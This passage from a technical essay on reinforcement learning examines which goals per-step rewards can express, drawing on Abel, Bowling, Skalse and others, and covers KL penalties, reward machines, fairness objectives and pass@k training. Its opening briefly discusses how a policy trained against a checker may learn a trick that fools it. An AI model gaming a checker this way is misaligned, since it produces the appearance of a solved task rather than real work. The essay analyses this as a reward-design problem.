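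The formula contains no information about which departures from the reference are bad. Two responses with the same reward keep the ratio they had under the reference policy, whatever the value of β. Suppose the reference gives a plain wrong answer 90% of the time, a correct solution 5% of the time and a trick that fools the checker 5% of the time. The wrong answer earns 0, and the solution and the trick both earn 1. With β = 0.25, the solution and the trick each rise to 43%. A larger β limits both equally, so the penalty can't hold back the trick without also holding back the solution.

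The size of the KL penalty also doesn't reflect how much harm a change would do. Suppose training raises the share of conversations that a model opens with "Hi" from 10% to 90%. The divergence is 1.76. If training instead raises the chance of deleting a user's files from one in a million to one in a thousand, the divergence is 0.006, about 300 times smaller. This is because the deletion is still rare, and the KL divergence weights each response by how often the new policy produces it. To penalize the deletion more than the greeting, the designer needs a reward that detects deletions and gives them a low enough score.

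## Goals that no per-step reward can express

Asking the designer for a better reward assumes that a suitable one exists. Richard Sutton, who helped prove the policy gradient theorem, proposed in 2004 that one always does. His *reward hypothesis* is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of rewards, each a single number.

The hypothesis is false when the set of states is fixed and rewards depend only on the current step. The smallest counterexample has two states and two actions.

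### Three meanings of "task"

Testing the hypothesis requires a definition of a task that does not mention reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who will maximize whatever per-step reward she gives him. The paper considers three forms Alice's task might take.

A designer may have a set of *acceptable policies*. A reward expresses the set if every policy in it has the same expected return and every other policy has a lower one. A looser version lets the acceptable policies differ in return, as long as each has a higher return than every policy outside the set.

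A designer's goal may be an *ordering of policies*, in which some are excellent, some tolerable and some disastrous, and some pairs may be left unranked. The reward must then give the policies expected returns that fall in the same order. An ordering carries more information than a best policy. On a grid with a goal and a fire, "reach the goal as fast as possible" picks out the best policy, but it does not rank a robot that never leaves the start against one that walks into the fire.

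Or she may have an *ordering of trajectories* of some fixed length. For example, she may prefer to reach the goal safely within thirty steps and, failing that, to reach a nearer landmark within twenty. The returns of individual trajectories must then follow her ordering.

For each of the three, Abel and colleagues prove that some combination of environment and task has no matching per-step reward. They assume finitely many states, deterministic policies and a given discount factor, and they don't consider whether training would find the best policy.

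### One recording in each language

A robot guides visitors through a two-room museum and plays a recording in each room, in either English or French. The designer wants each language played exactly once, in either order. The state is the room, so there are four deterministic policies. EF plays English in the first room and French in the second, and FE, EE and FF are named the same way. Only EF and FE are acceptable.

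Let d₁ and d₂ be the visit frequencies of the two rooms. The route of the tour determines them, whatever the robot plays. With r₁(E) as the reward for playing English in the first room, and so on, the expected returns are

V(EF) = d₁ r₁(E) + d₂ r₂(F)

V(FE) = d₁ r₁(F) + d₂ r₂(E)

V(EE) = d₁ r₁(E) + d₂ r₂(E)

V(FF) = d₁ r₁(F) + d₂ r₂(F).

The first two lines contain the same four products as the last two, so

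V(EE) + V(FF) = V(EF) + V(FE).

Suppose some reward makes EF and FE both optimal, each with return V. Then V(EE) and V(FF) add up to 2V. Neither can exceed V, because V is the highest return, so both equal V and all four policies are optimal. Allowing EF and FE to have different returns doesn't help. If each beat both EE and FF, V(EF) + V(FE) would be greater than V(EE) + V(FF), but the two sums must be equal.

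Abel and colleagues use this example, with unnamed states and actions, for all three kinds of task. Expected return is linear in visit frequencies, and EF and FE have the same average visit frequencies as EE and FF. The two pairs therefore have the same average return, so no per-step reward can give both policies in one pair a higher return than both policies in the other.

The fixed tour keeps the algebra short, but the failure is more general. In a Markov decision process, an action that is optimal in one state remains optimal whichever optimal action the policy takes in another. If the robot reaches both rooms, and one optimal policy plays English in the first while another plays English in the second, then a policy that plays English in both is also optimal. Abel and colleagues note that no choice of discount factor or transition probabilities avoids this.

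The instruction "always move in the same direction" fails in the same way. Suppose a robot may start anywhere on a grid, its state is its position, and the designer accepts always-left, always-right, always-up and always-down. If always-left is optimal, then left is an optimal action in every square. The same holds for the other three directions, so every action is optimal in every square, and a robot that wanders at random does as well as one that goes straight. The reward lacks information about how the robot has been moving. If the robot always started in the middle of the grid, its position would supply that information, and a reward for moving outward along the central row and column would make straight runs the best trajectories.

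Abel and colleagues also give a task that fails because it distinguishes between two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. These policies have the same visit frequencies, so no reward can favour one over the other. This makes no difference while the environment stays the same, but it may matter if the environment changes, for example if someone opens a door that was locked throughout training.

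### Testing whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that finds a suitable per-step reward or shows that none exists. It treats the rewards as unknowns. Once a policy's visit frequencies are known, its expected return is a weighted sum of those unknowns, so the requirement that one policy score higher than another is a linear inequality. *Linear programming*, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints, then finds the rewards that give the widest gap ε between acceptable and unacceptable policies. If this ε is positive, those rewards express the task.

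For the museum, the constraints are

V(EF) = V(FE), V(EE) + ε ≤ V(EF), and V(FF) + ε ≤ V(EF).

Adding the two inequalities gives V(EE) + V(FF) + 2ε ≤ V(EF) + V(FE). The two sums of values are equal, so ε cannot be positive, and the procedure reports that no reward exists.

The constraints need to cover only the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. A sequence of single-state improvements leads from any policy to an optimal one. If all these neighbouring policies score below the acceptable set, no such sequence can leave the set, so the optimum lies inside it and policies further away score lower still.

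The running time grows modestly with the size of the environment and the number of policies listed, but that number can be enormous. An environment with three actions has 81 deterministic policies if it has four states, and about 3.5 billion if it has twenty. The method also requires that rewards can be any real numbers. Abel and colleagues prove that if every reward must be 0 or 1, deciding whether an ordering of policies is expressible is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method.

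They used the procedure to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. Their standard environment had four states, three actions and random transitions. They varied the number of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, and the size and variety of the sets of acceptable policies. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets and counted how many a per-step reward could express. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks were inexpressible. The expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. This is consistent with the museum example, where EF and FE differ in every state.

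More tasks passed under the looser version, in which acceptable policies may differ in return. Suppose the museum wants at least one English recording, so that EE, EF and FE are all acceptable. If those three have equal returns, then by the equation above FF must have the same return. A reward of 1 for each English recording puts FF last but EE first, so training will favour a second English recording that the designer didn't ask for.

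The experiment is evidence that inexpressible tasks are not rare in small environments. It is weaker evidence about tasks that people want done, because nobody would choose a set of policies at random. Abel and colleagues also caution that the trends may depend on their choice of environments.

A task may need different rewards in different environments. Suppose a designer wants a robot to press a red button in the kitchen and a green one in the hall. In one building, red keeps the robot where it is and green moves it to the other room. The desired policy ends up in the kitchen, so a reward of 1 for being in the kitchen and −1 for being in the hall expresses the task. In another building the buttons have the opposite effects, so the desired policy ends up in the hall and the rewards must be swapped. No single reward for being in a room works in both buildings. Abel and colleagues conclude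 that a designer may have to know exactly which environment the agent will inhabit.

Their proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone, though they suspect similar cases exist for other per-step rewards. In this example, a reward that also depends on the action works in both buildings. It is 1 for pressing red in the kitchen or green in the hall, and 0 otherwise.

### One policy is always expressible

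The same device makes any single deterministic policy optimal. The designer gives a reward of 1 for each action the chosen policy would take and 0 for every other action. The chosen policy then earns the maximum reward at every step, and any policy that takes a different action in a state it reaches earns less. For example, a museum that settles for EF can reward English in the first room and French in the second.

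One reason to care about sets and orderings is that specifying a single target policy requires the designer to know the right action in every state, and a designer who knows that could train the agent to imitate that policy.

The order in which a reward ranks suboptimal policies also matters, because training usually stops before it reaches the optimum. Suppose the chosen policy lands an aircraft in 100 steps, and the reward is one point for each action that matches it, without discounting. A policy that copies the first 99 actions and crashes on the last scores 99. A policy that lands safely on a parallel runway might match only 60 actions and score 60. The reward has the right optimum, but it scores the crash above the safe landing, so a half-trained policy may be one that crashes. For this reason, *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani,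 Williams et al., 2023) judges objectives by the orderings of policies they can produce.

### Giving the reward a memory

The museum robot's reward cannot depend on what the robot played earlier, because the state records only the room. The designer can fix this by adding the first recording's language to the state and giving a reward of 1 in the second room if the languages differ. Alternatively, the designer can leave the states unchanged and score the finished tour, with 1 for EF or FE and 0 for EE or FF.

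Both express the task, but they differ in how easily a policy learns it. Let p be the probability that the robot plays English in the first room and q the probability that it does so in the second. If only the score has access to the whole tour, the expected return is

J = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

The slope of J with respect to p is 1 − 2q, and with respect to q it is 1 − 2p. A new robot that chooses at random has p = q = 0.5, so both slopes and the average policy-gradient update are zero. Only the noise in individual updates moves the policy towards EF or FE.

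If the robot's state also includes the first recording, it can have one probability of English after English, q₁, and another after French, q₂. Then

J = p(1 − q₁) + (1 − p)q₂.

At p = 0.5, the slopes are −0.5 for q₁ and +0.5 for q₂, so training immediately starts lowering q₁ and raising q₂.

Adding the whole past to the state would always work, but with four possible moves there are about a trillion different sequences of 20 moves. Most goals require remembering far less. For "always move in the same direction", the state only has to include the direction of the first move, which has five possible values, counting "not moved yet". A grid of 100 squares then has at most 500 states.

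A *reward machine* stores such a summary. It is a small diagram of stages, with arrows that show which events lead from one stage to the next and what reward each move gives. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) uses the example of a mining game in which the agent has to pick up equipment, then find gold or platinum, then carry the ore to a market without stepping into a trap. The machine moves from its initial stage to a second when the agent finds equipment, and then to a "gold" or a "platinum" stage, depending on which ore the agent finds. Arriving at the market then ends the task with a reward of 1 for gold or 1.1 for platinum, and a trap ends it with 0. Visiting the market before finding ore gives no reward, and ore found without equipment does not count.

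The reward depends on the agent's history, but if the state includes both the agent's square and the machine's stage, the reward depends only on the current step and ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms apply. This multiplies the number of states by the number of stages, and the agent may have to learn how to cross the same square separately in each stage. A method that Corazza and colleagues describe reduces this repeated learning. After each move, it calculates the reward the move would have earned in every stage and updates the estimated action values for all of them, so the agent learns something from one trip to the market about arriving with gold, with platinum and with nothing. A plain policy-gradient update doesn't have this benefit because it uses only the trajectory that occurred.

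Someone also has to supply the machine and a way to detect events such as "found gold". Some algorithms infer the machine from the rewards the agent receives, but they can fail when those rewards are noisy. If rewards depend on fluctuating market prices, for example, either no machine fits the data exactly or the inferred one grows to fit the noise. Corazza and colleagues address this with machines whose arrows carry probability distributions of rewards instead of fixed numbers.

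Memory does not rescue every goal:

| Goal | Per-step reward on the original states | Reward with memory, or a score for the whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| One recording in each language, in either order | No | Yes |
| Move in one direction, whichever it is | No | Yes |
| At least one English recording, with no further preference | Only by favouring some acceptable policies | Yes |
| A particular action in a room the robot never enters | No | No |
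| Reach the dock on at least half of all attempts, with no credit for more | No | No |

No per-step reward can express the last goal, because the goal concerns how often something happens across many attempts, and the score for one attempt depends only on that attempt.

A language model's state includes all the text so far, so a request for one English and one French paragraph in the same response doesn't cause this difficulty. The difficulty can return if an agent works for so long that its earlier actions drop out of its context.

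### The five axioms

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact condition for when a per-step reward can express a goal, which individual counterexamples cannot do. It describes a goal as a preference between *gambles*, which are probability distributions over histories of observations and actions. It also assumes that a designer's preference between policies depends only on the histories the policies produce, which excludes preferences about what the robot would do in rooms it never enters. Under these assumptions, a per-step reward expresses the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

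The first four axioms come from the economic theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Preferences satisfy all four if and only if each history can be assigned a number, its *utility*, such that one gamble is preferred to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. A utility is a trajectory-level reward, so anyone who accepts the four axioms can express their goal by scoring finished trajectories.

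The fifth, *temporal γ-indifference*, is new and turns the trajectory score into a per-step reward. Let t be a single step, and let A and B be two possible futures. In terms of utilities, the axiom is

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)),

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1. Putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them, but it cannot reverse it, and the shrinkage depends only on the step. If γ(t) = 1, a fair coin toss between "t, then A" and "B" is exactly as good as one between "t, then B" and "A", so the designer doesn't mind which future the extra step delays.

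The reward follows in one line. Rearranging the equation shows that u(t, then A) − γ(t)u(A) equals u(t, then B) − γ(t)u(B), so this quantity is the same for every future. Call it r(t). Then

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for any history h, which is the usual discounted sum, one step at a time. The discount may vary from step to step, a freedom that Abel and colleagues did not allow in their theorems.

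The museum goal breaks the fifth axiom. Let A be a French recording in the second room and B an English one. The designer prefers A if the recording in the first room was English, and B if it was French. The axiom rules this out because both preferences would have to agree with the sign of u(A) − u(B), which is the same in either case.

Each axiom has a price for a designer who rejects it:

| Axiom | Requirement | What a designer who rejects it gives up |
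|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good | A ranking of all policies |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | The guarantee of a best policy, even among three |
| Independence | Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes which is better | Judging each attempt separately by its own score |
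| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | A finite rate of exchange between goals |
| Temporal γ-indifference | The same first step never reverses a preference between futures | A per-step reward, though a trajectory-level score remains |

Some of these rejections are reasonable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that anyone who regards happiness and justice as incomparable rejects completeness. A designer who refuses to accept any risk of death, however small, for any gain in convenience rejects continuity.

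The delivery robot earns 9 for taking the short cut through the hall and 7 for going round, but its manager allows the short cut on at most 10% of trips. The manager prefers always going round, which earns an average of 7 per trip, to using the hall on 20% of trips, which earns 7.4 but breaks the limit. If a fair coin decides before each trip whether the robot follows its plan or goes round, the first plan still earns 7. The second now uses the hall on 10% of trips and earns 7.2 within the limit, so the manager prefers it. Mixing both plans with the same alternative has reversed the preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues make the same point with a small constructed environment.

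Enlarging the state repairs failures of temporal γ-indifference, and Bowling and colleagues also recommend it for some risk-sensitive goals. It does not help with the hall, because the manager objects to how often short cuts occur over many trips, and no record of a single trip contains that information.

Someone might object that people routinely violate these axioms, as psychologists have shown in many experiments. Bowling and colleagues reply that the theorem concerns the goals a person would state, not how well the person's behaviour serves them. This answers the objection only for people who would correct their stated preferences once shown the conflict. It does not help a designer who believes, after reflection, that two goods are incomparable.

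Bowling and colleagues define goals without reference to an environment, so the axioms also cover histories that a particular environment may never produce. A goal can therefore break an axiom in general and still have a per-step reward in the agent's environment. If the first room of the museum has only a French recording, "each language once" reduces to English in the second room, which is easy to reward.

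### Is one number enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further than the reward hypothesis, arguing that intelligence and all its associated abilities can arise from maximizing a reward in a sufficiently rich environment. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that the reward would have to be a list of numbers, one for each objective.

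Silver and colleagues had already written that a single number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. They also argued that methods for special cases, such as multiple objectives, usually do not generalize, while a solution to the general problem covers the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues answer that the multi-objective problem is the general one, since a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry. They add that no fixed set of weights can produce certain compromises between objectives, and that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost immediately when its priorities change. An agent that has only observed the total reward lacks the information to do this.

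The adaptation argument is good, but it concerns learning more than expression, because a single reward can still express each new set of priorities once somebody has chosen them. The evidence from biology is less convincing. Vamplew and colleagues argue that animals have separate drives for hunger, thirst and pain that could not be combined into one signal, because pain requires an immediate response while hunger can wait for days. A reward that depends on the animal's state can handle that difference by making food worth little an hour after a meal and a great deal after two days. The existence of several signals in animals therefore doesn't settle whether one number could summarize the trade-offs between them.

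The theorem of Abel and colleagues doesn't refute *Reward is enough* either, and Singh and Precup co-wrote both papers. The theorem shows that in some environments there are tasks that no per-step reward can express. Silver and colleagues needed only that some reward in some rich environment would produce intelligence, which could be true even if per-step rewards can't express many tasks. The theorem is more relevant to a designer who has a definite task.

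*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) offers a way to separate the two questions by comparing a reward function to a sentence and the preferences it induces over policies to the sentence's meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Doubling every reward leaves the preferences unchanged, so the two reward functions express the same goal, just as "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" describe the same event. Small changes to a reward function can also alter its meaning. Suppose a marathon runner gets a reward for each day she runs faster than the day before. Unless slowing down carries a matching penalty, her best plan is to keep slowing down and speeding up again.

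On this reading, a form of reward is like a language, and a designer choosing one has to consider both what it can express and what it is convenient for. Per-step rewards are popular largely for their convenience, since they allow dynamic programming, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. Abel and Ho list average reward, constraints and temporal logic among the languages that can express more.

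Their summary overstates the 2021 theorem. They state that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no per-step reward can express, but Abel and colleagues proved only that some do. The broader claim is false for an environment with a single state, where a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others always expresses the set.

### Seventeen ways to state an objective

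A designer who finds per-step rewards too limited might look for a language that can express everything. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 candidate languages. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they proved whether the first language can produce every ordering of policies that the second can, in every finite environment. The policies they considered may be random but have no memory of their own.

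One of the 17 is *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events. It combines ordinary "and", "or" and "not" with operators for "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". The instruction "reach the dock eventually and never enter the wet square" is

eventually(dock) and always(not wet).

A trajectory either satisfies the formula or does not, and the objective is the probability that it does. A formula is often easier to write than a reward because the designer does not have to decide how many points to deduct for a wet square. However, in an environment without randomness, each deterministic policy scores 0 or 1, so no formula can rank three of them in strict order. A per-step reward often can, by giving each policy a different return.

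Temporal logic can express an absolute "never". Suppose a robot patrols forever and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of entering the wet square on each round. With a penalty of 2 and γ = 0.99 per round, the expected discounted penalty is 0.001 × 2/(1 − 0.99) = 0.2, and it shrinks smoothly towards zero as the risk does. Under the formula "always(not wet)", this policy scores 0, because the robot is certain to enter the square eventually, while a policy with no risk scores 1. Subramani and colleagues prove that per-step rewards and reward machines cannot produce such a jump, because a tiny change in the policy always changes the scores they give only slightly.

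The score's jump at zero risk matches the goal accurately, but it is useless as a training signal because reducing the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million leaves the score at 0, so the gradient is zero. A softmax policy never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so it would need an action mask to score above 0.

A third language, the *limit-average reward*, is the average reward per step over an endless run. It weights every step equally, however distant, so anything that happens only at the start has no effect on it. A robot that breaks a vase on its first day and behaves perfectly from then on has the same limit average as one that never broke anything.

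Subramani and colleagues prove that each of five languages for specifying tasks can express a task that the other four cannot. Three of them are reward machines, temporal logic and limit averages. The fourth adds a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities, as an entropy bonus does, and the fifth applies a function to the expected return.

Arbitrary scores for whole trajectories can express any goal in the first three languages, because a reward machine, a temporal formula and a limit average each assign a number to a trajectory, but they can't express every goal in the other two. For example, suppose the goal is to reach the dock on at least half of all attempts, with no credit for more. A threshold on the average success rate expresses this goal easily. A trajectory score can't, because any score that favours reaching the dock also favours reaching it more often.

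More general languages rank policies by their visit frequencies or list all policies in order. Subramani and colleagues suspect that no general method can optimize the most expressive languages in practice, and they conclude that none of the 17 is both the most expressive and easy to train on. Some of their equivalences also depend on unrealistic precision. For example, they show that applying an arbitrary function to an ordinary discounted return is as expressive as scoring whole trajectories. Suitable rewards give every trajectory a different return, so the function can identify the trajectory from its return. But a computer that stores a limited number of digits could not tell all those returns apart.

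Subramani and colleagues also point out that, in an environment with finitely many possible trajectories, an ordering of policies must violate continuity or independence if it depends only on the gambles the policies produce and no trajectory score can express it. They therefore wonder how much a designer gains by going beyond trajectory scores. A designer who accepts both axioms gains nothing in such environments. The manager who limits short cuts to 10% of trips rejects independence for an ordinary practical reason, and needs an objective that depends on many trips at once.

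## Goals about the spread of behaviour

The manager who allows short cuts on at most 10% of trips cares about the spread of the robot's behaviour, not its average. Spread also matters to an investor who wants to avoid large losses, a relief agency that wants every village to get supplies, and a programmer who can test ten drafts and wants them all to be different. The investor only needs to change how each attempt is scored, but the agency and the programmer need an objective that depends on everything the policy might do. Another goal, that an agent should make only changes someone can undo, depends on facts the agent may never learn from its attempts.

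### Avoiding risk

An agent can choose an option that always returns 5, or one that returns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher expected return, 5.5, so ordinary training teaches the agent to choose it. To make the agent cautious, a designer can score each attempt by the square root of its return. The safe option then scores √5 ≈ 2.24, higher than the risky option's average of 0.5 × √11 ≈ 1.66.

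This objective has the form E[f(R)], where f is a curved function of one trajectory's return. It is as easy to train on as any other trajectory-level reward, but the designer has to apply f to each return before averaging. Taking the square root of the average instead would not change how policies rank, since √5.5 is still larger than √5.

A per-step reward generally can't do the same. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that if two per-step rewards put every conceivable sequence of states and actions in the same order, and γ is at least 0.5, then one return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. So no per-step reward has a return equal to the square root of another's.

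This is because a per-step reward always has some optimal policy that ignores what the agent has already earned, while under the square root past earnings matter. If the agent starts with 100, the sure job takes its score to √105 ≈ 10.25 and the gamble takes it to an average of (√111 + √100)/2 ≈ 10.27, so it should now gamble. The gamble becomes the better choice once the agent's earnings pass about 10.

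The proof covers sequences that a particular environment may never produce. Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one route leads to each state, so the state identifies the full history. In such an environment, a per-step reward can reproduce any function of the return. They give the exception little weight because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward would fail in a different one. However, the exception normally applies to a language model writing a single response, because its state is the whole text so far.

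### What the agent could have done

Skalse and Abate also discuss the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". The agent must always have a way back, whether or not it uses it. Suppose a robot starts outside a storeroom, goes in and finishes its work there. In one building the storeroom door opens from the inside, and in another it locks behind the robot. The robot's trajectory is the same in both buildings, but it follows the instruction only in the first.

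A *modal* goal concerns what is possible and not only what happens. Formally, it is a reward that depends on the transition probabilities as well as the state and action, such as 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which the start cannot be reached. For any one environment, some ordinary per-step reward provably ranks policies in the same way. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the dependence on transition probabilities makes no real difference.

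For a known building, the designer can list the rooms that trap the robot and penalize each one. Writing that reward requires a map, and designers often use reinforcement learning because they don't have one. Training may not provide the missing information either, since a robot that never tries the storeroom door gathers no evidence about it. With a simulator that can save its state, a designer could pause an attempt and let a second policy try to get back to the start. But the second policy might fail only because it isn't very good, even when a way back exists.

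These goals are worth the trouble if the training environment is imperfect. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent trained in a simulator and then used in the real world. If the simulator understates how easily the agent slips, a policy that only avoids falling into a pit in simulation may walk along its edge. Avoiding every place from which the agent could quickly fall in leaves some margin for error.

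### The worse-served village

Every morning an agency's truck takes supplies to one of two villages, A or B. The village it visits gets a reward of 1, and the other gets 0. The truck goes to A with probability p, and the agency wants to maximise the reward of whichever village gets less.

Scoring each trip by its lower reward is useless, because one village always gets 0. The average of this score is 0 for every p. The agency instead wants to maximize the smaller of the two *expected* rewards,

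min(p, 1 − p),

which is highest at p = 0.5, where each village gets a delivery on half of all days.

Suppose a truck visits village A with probability p and village B otherwise. No fixed score for each trip can make a particular mix of the two villages the only best policy. If a trip to A scores a and a trip to B scores b, the expected score is pa + (1 − p)b, which is linear in p. When a and b differ, the best policy is to always visit the higher-scoring village, and when they are equal, every policy is equally good.

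Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, given several per-step rewards and a rule that ranks policies by their expected returns, one per-step reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule is equivalent to ranking by a fixed weighted sum of those returns. A single reward therefore cannot represent the goal of maximizing the lowest of several returns, unless the same one is always lowest. Apart from similar special cases, it also cannot represent maximizing the number of returns that reach a target, or maximizing one return subject to a minimum for another. They compare the theorem to a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi, who showed that, under certain assumptions, a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' preferences.

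The agency could instead treat a month as one attempt and score it by the number of deliveries to whichever village received fewer. A truck that remembered its earlier trips would then learn to guarantee an even split each month, instead of only an even chance each day. But it would learn more slowly, because it would get one score a month instead of one a day.

### A reward that changes with the policy

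The agency can also keep the daily attempts and change the reward as training proceeds. Expected return multiplies each visit frequency d(s, a) by a fixed reward and adds the results. A more general objective is any smooth function f of those frequencies. The chain rule gives its gradient:

∇f = Σ (∂f/∂d(s, a)) × ∇d(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

For an ordinary reward, the derivative ∂f/∂d(s, a) is r(s, a), whatever the policy. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) proves that the policy gradient theorem of Sutton and colleagues also holds for the general objective if the reward is

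r(s, a) = ∂f/∂d(s, a), evaluated at the current policy's visit frequencies.

For example, suppose a cleaning robot chooses one room per attempt and should copy an expert who chooses the kitchen 30% of the time and the hall 70% of the time. The objective is minus the sum of squared differences between the robot's frequencies and the expert's. Its derivative with respect to the robot's frequency for a given room is 2 × (expert's frequency − robot's frequency).

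| Robot's share of kitchen visits | Reward for the kitchen | Reward for the hall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.4 | +0.4 |

The robot earns a reward for visiting the kitchen when it goes there too rarely and a penalty when it goes too often. The designer specifies the function f, and f and the current policy together determine the reward for a given action.

In the village example, the derivative is 1 for a trip to the worse-served village and 0 for a trip to the other. The reward switches suddenly when p crosses 0.5, so Skalse and Abate suggest a smoothed minimum. They also sketch a policy-gradient method for any smooth function of several expected returns, but leave building it to future work.

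The method needs a good estimate of the visit frequencies. If the truck goes to A with probability 0.7, a batch of four trips still has an 8% chance of containing more trips to B, and the update would then reward trips to A. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) raises the general objection that functions of expected rewards usually have no gradient estimate that is both correct on average and directly computable from samples.

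*Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* proposes keeping a running estimate of the frequencies from the same trajectories that train the policy. It predicts that this will work about as well as ordinary policy gradients, but reports no experiments. It also cites a 2020 proof by Junyu Zhang, Alec Koppel and others that, under some conditions, following the exact gradient reaches the best policy when the objective is concave. The squared-difference goal and the minimum are both concave. Counting visits is practical for two rooms, but a language model almost never writes the same long response twice, so a designer has to count broader outcomes, such as whether the response was correct.

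### Two attempts at the same problem

Suppose a model can attack a certain type of problem by algebra or by trial and error. Exactly one of the methods works on each problem, algebra on 60% of them and trial and error on the other 40%, and the model cannot tell in advance which it will be. Let x be the probability that it chooses algebra. A single attempt succeeds with probability

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x,

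so the best policy always uses algebra and succeeds 60% of the time.

Now give the model two independent attempts at each problem and count a success if either works. This is pass@2. Both attempts fail if algebra was right and the model tried the other method twice, or the reverse, so

pass@2 = 1 − 0.6(1 − x)² − 0.4x².

Setting the derivative, 1.2(1 − x) − 0.8x, to zero gives x = 0.6. The 60/40 mix succeeds on 76% of problems, while always using algebra still succeeds on 60%, because a second attempt by the same method adds nothing. GX-Chen and colleagues derive a formula for any number of attempts, which gives:

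| Attempts per problem | Best share of algebra | Chance that at least one attempt succeeds | Chance that any one attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 76% | 52% |
| 3 | 55% | 88% | 51% |
| 8 | 51% | 99.6% | 50% |

The last column shows the drawback of a more varied policy. A user who sees only one answer is better off with the policy that always uses algebra. Extra attempts help only if a test suite or a person can pick out the right one.

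A fixed score for each attempt cannot make 60/40 the unique best policy, for the same reason as in the village example. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney et al., 2025) uses the term *set reinforcement learning* for objectives that score several attempts together and that no score for one attempt can reproduce. The average reward of a group doesn't qualify, because it has the same expected value as the reward of a single attempt.

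However, maximizing pass@k does not always require variety. The mix was best only because the model didn't know which method would work. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that with one fixed reward, pass@k always has a deterministic optimum. If a prompt has ten correct answers and the model knows one of them, giving that answer every time achieves a pass@k of 100%. A designer who wants all ten has to specify that goal another way.

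### Training for pass@k

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a prompt succeeds. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its gradient is

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ × ∇p.

This is the ordinary gradient for a single attempt, ∇p, times a weight. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, interpret the weight as k times the probability that the other k − 1 attempts all fail, which is when one more success makes a difference. For k = 8 the weight is:

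| Success rate of one attempt | Weight in pass@8 training |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5 |
| 10% | 3.8 |
| 50% | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.0000008 |

Pass@8 training gives more weight than ordinary training to prompts that the model solves less than about 26% of the time, and almost no weight to prompts the model usually solves. Like ordinary training, it gets no gradient from prompts the model can never solve.

The simplest way to train on pass@k is to give every attempt in a group of k a reward of 1 if any of them succeeds. The resulting gradient estimate is correct on average but noisy. A failed attempt earns full reward whenever it shares a group with a successful one, a problem that *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls "hitchhiking". *RSPO* instead weights each attempt by its own contribution to the group's result.

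It also handles graded scores, where the objective is the expected best score among k attempts. A policy that always scores 6 has a higher average than one that scores 10 or 0 with equal chances, 6 against 5. With two attempts, however, the second policy has the higher expected best score, 7.5 against 6. This objective can therefore make an agent seek risk, whereas the square root made it cautious.

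Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, reduce the noise by averaging over every possible group. They sample n attempts and consider all the sets of k that one could draw from them. With four attempts and k = 2, the rewards before they subtract a baseline are:

| Correct attempts out of four | Reward for a correct attempt | Reward for a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
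| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A wrong attempt gets some credit because a randomly chosen partner might be correct. If three of the four attempts are correct, every pair contains a success, so all four earn the same reward and the baseline cancels it.

Two language models were trained on mathematics, programming and the easier puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a test of inferring rules from coloured grids. Each training step used 16 attempts per prompt. The table gives success rates on held-out problems, in per cent, averaged over three runs.

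| Model and task | Trained with k = 1: pass@1 | Trained with k = 1: pass@16 | Trained with k = 8: pass@1 | Trained with k = 8: pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 22.2 | 42.6 | 20.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 51.2 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, programming | 37.7 | 61.0 | 35.8 | 71.9 |
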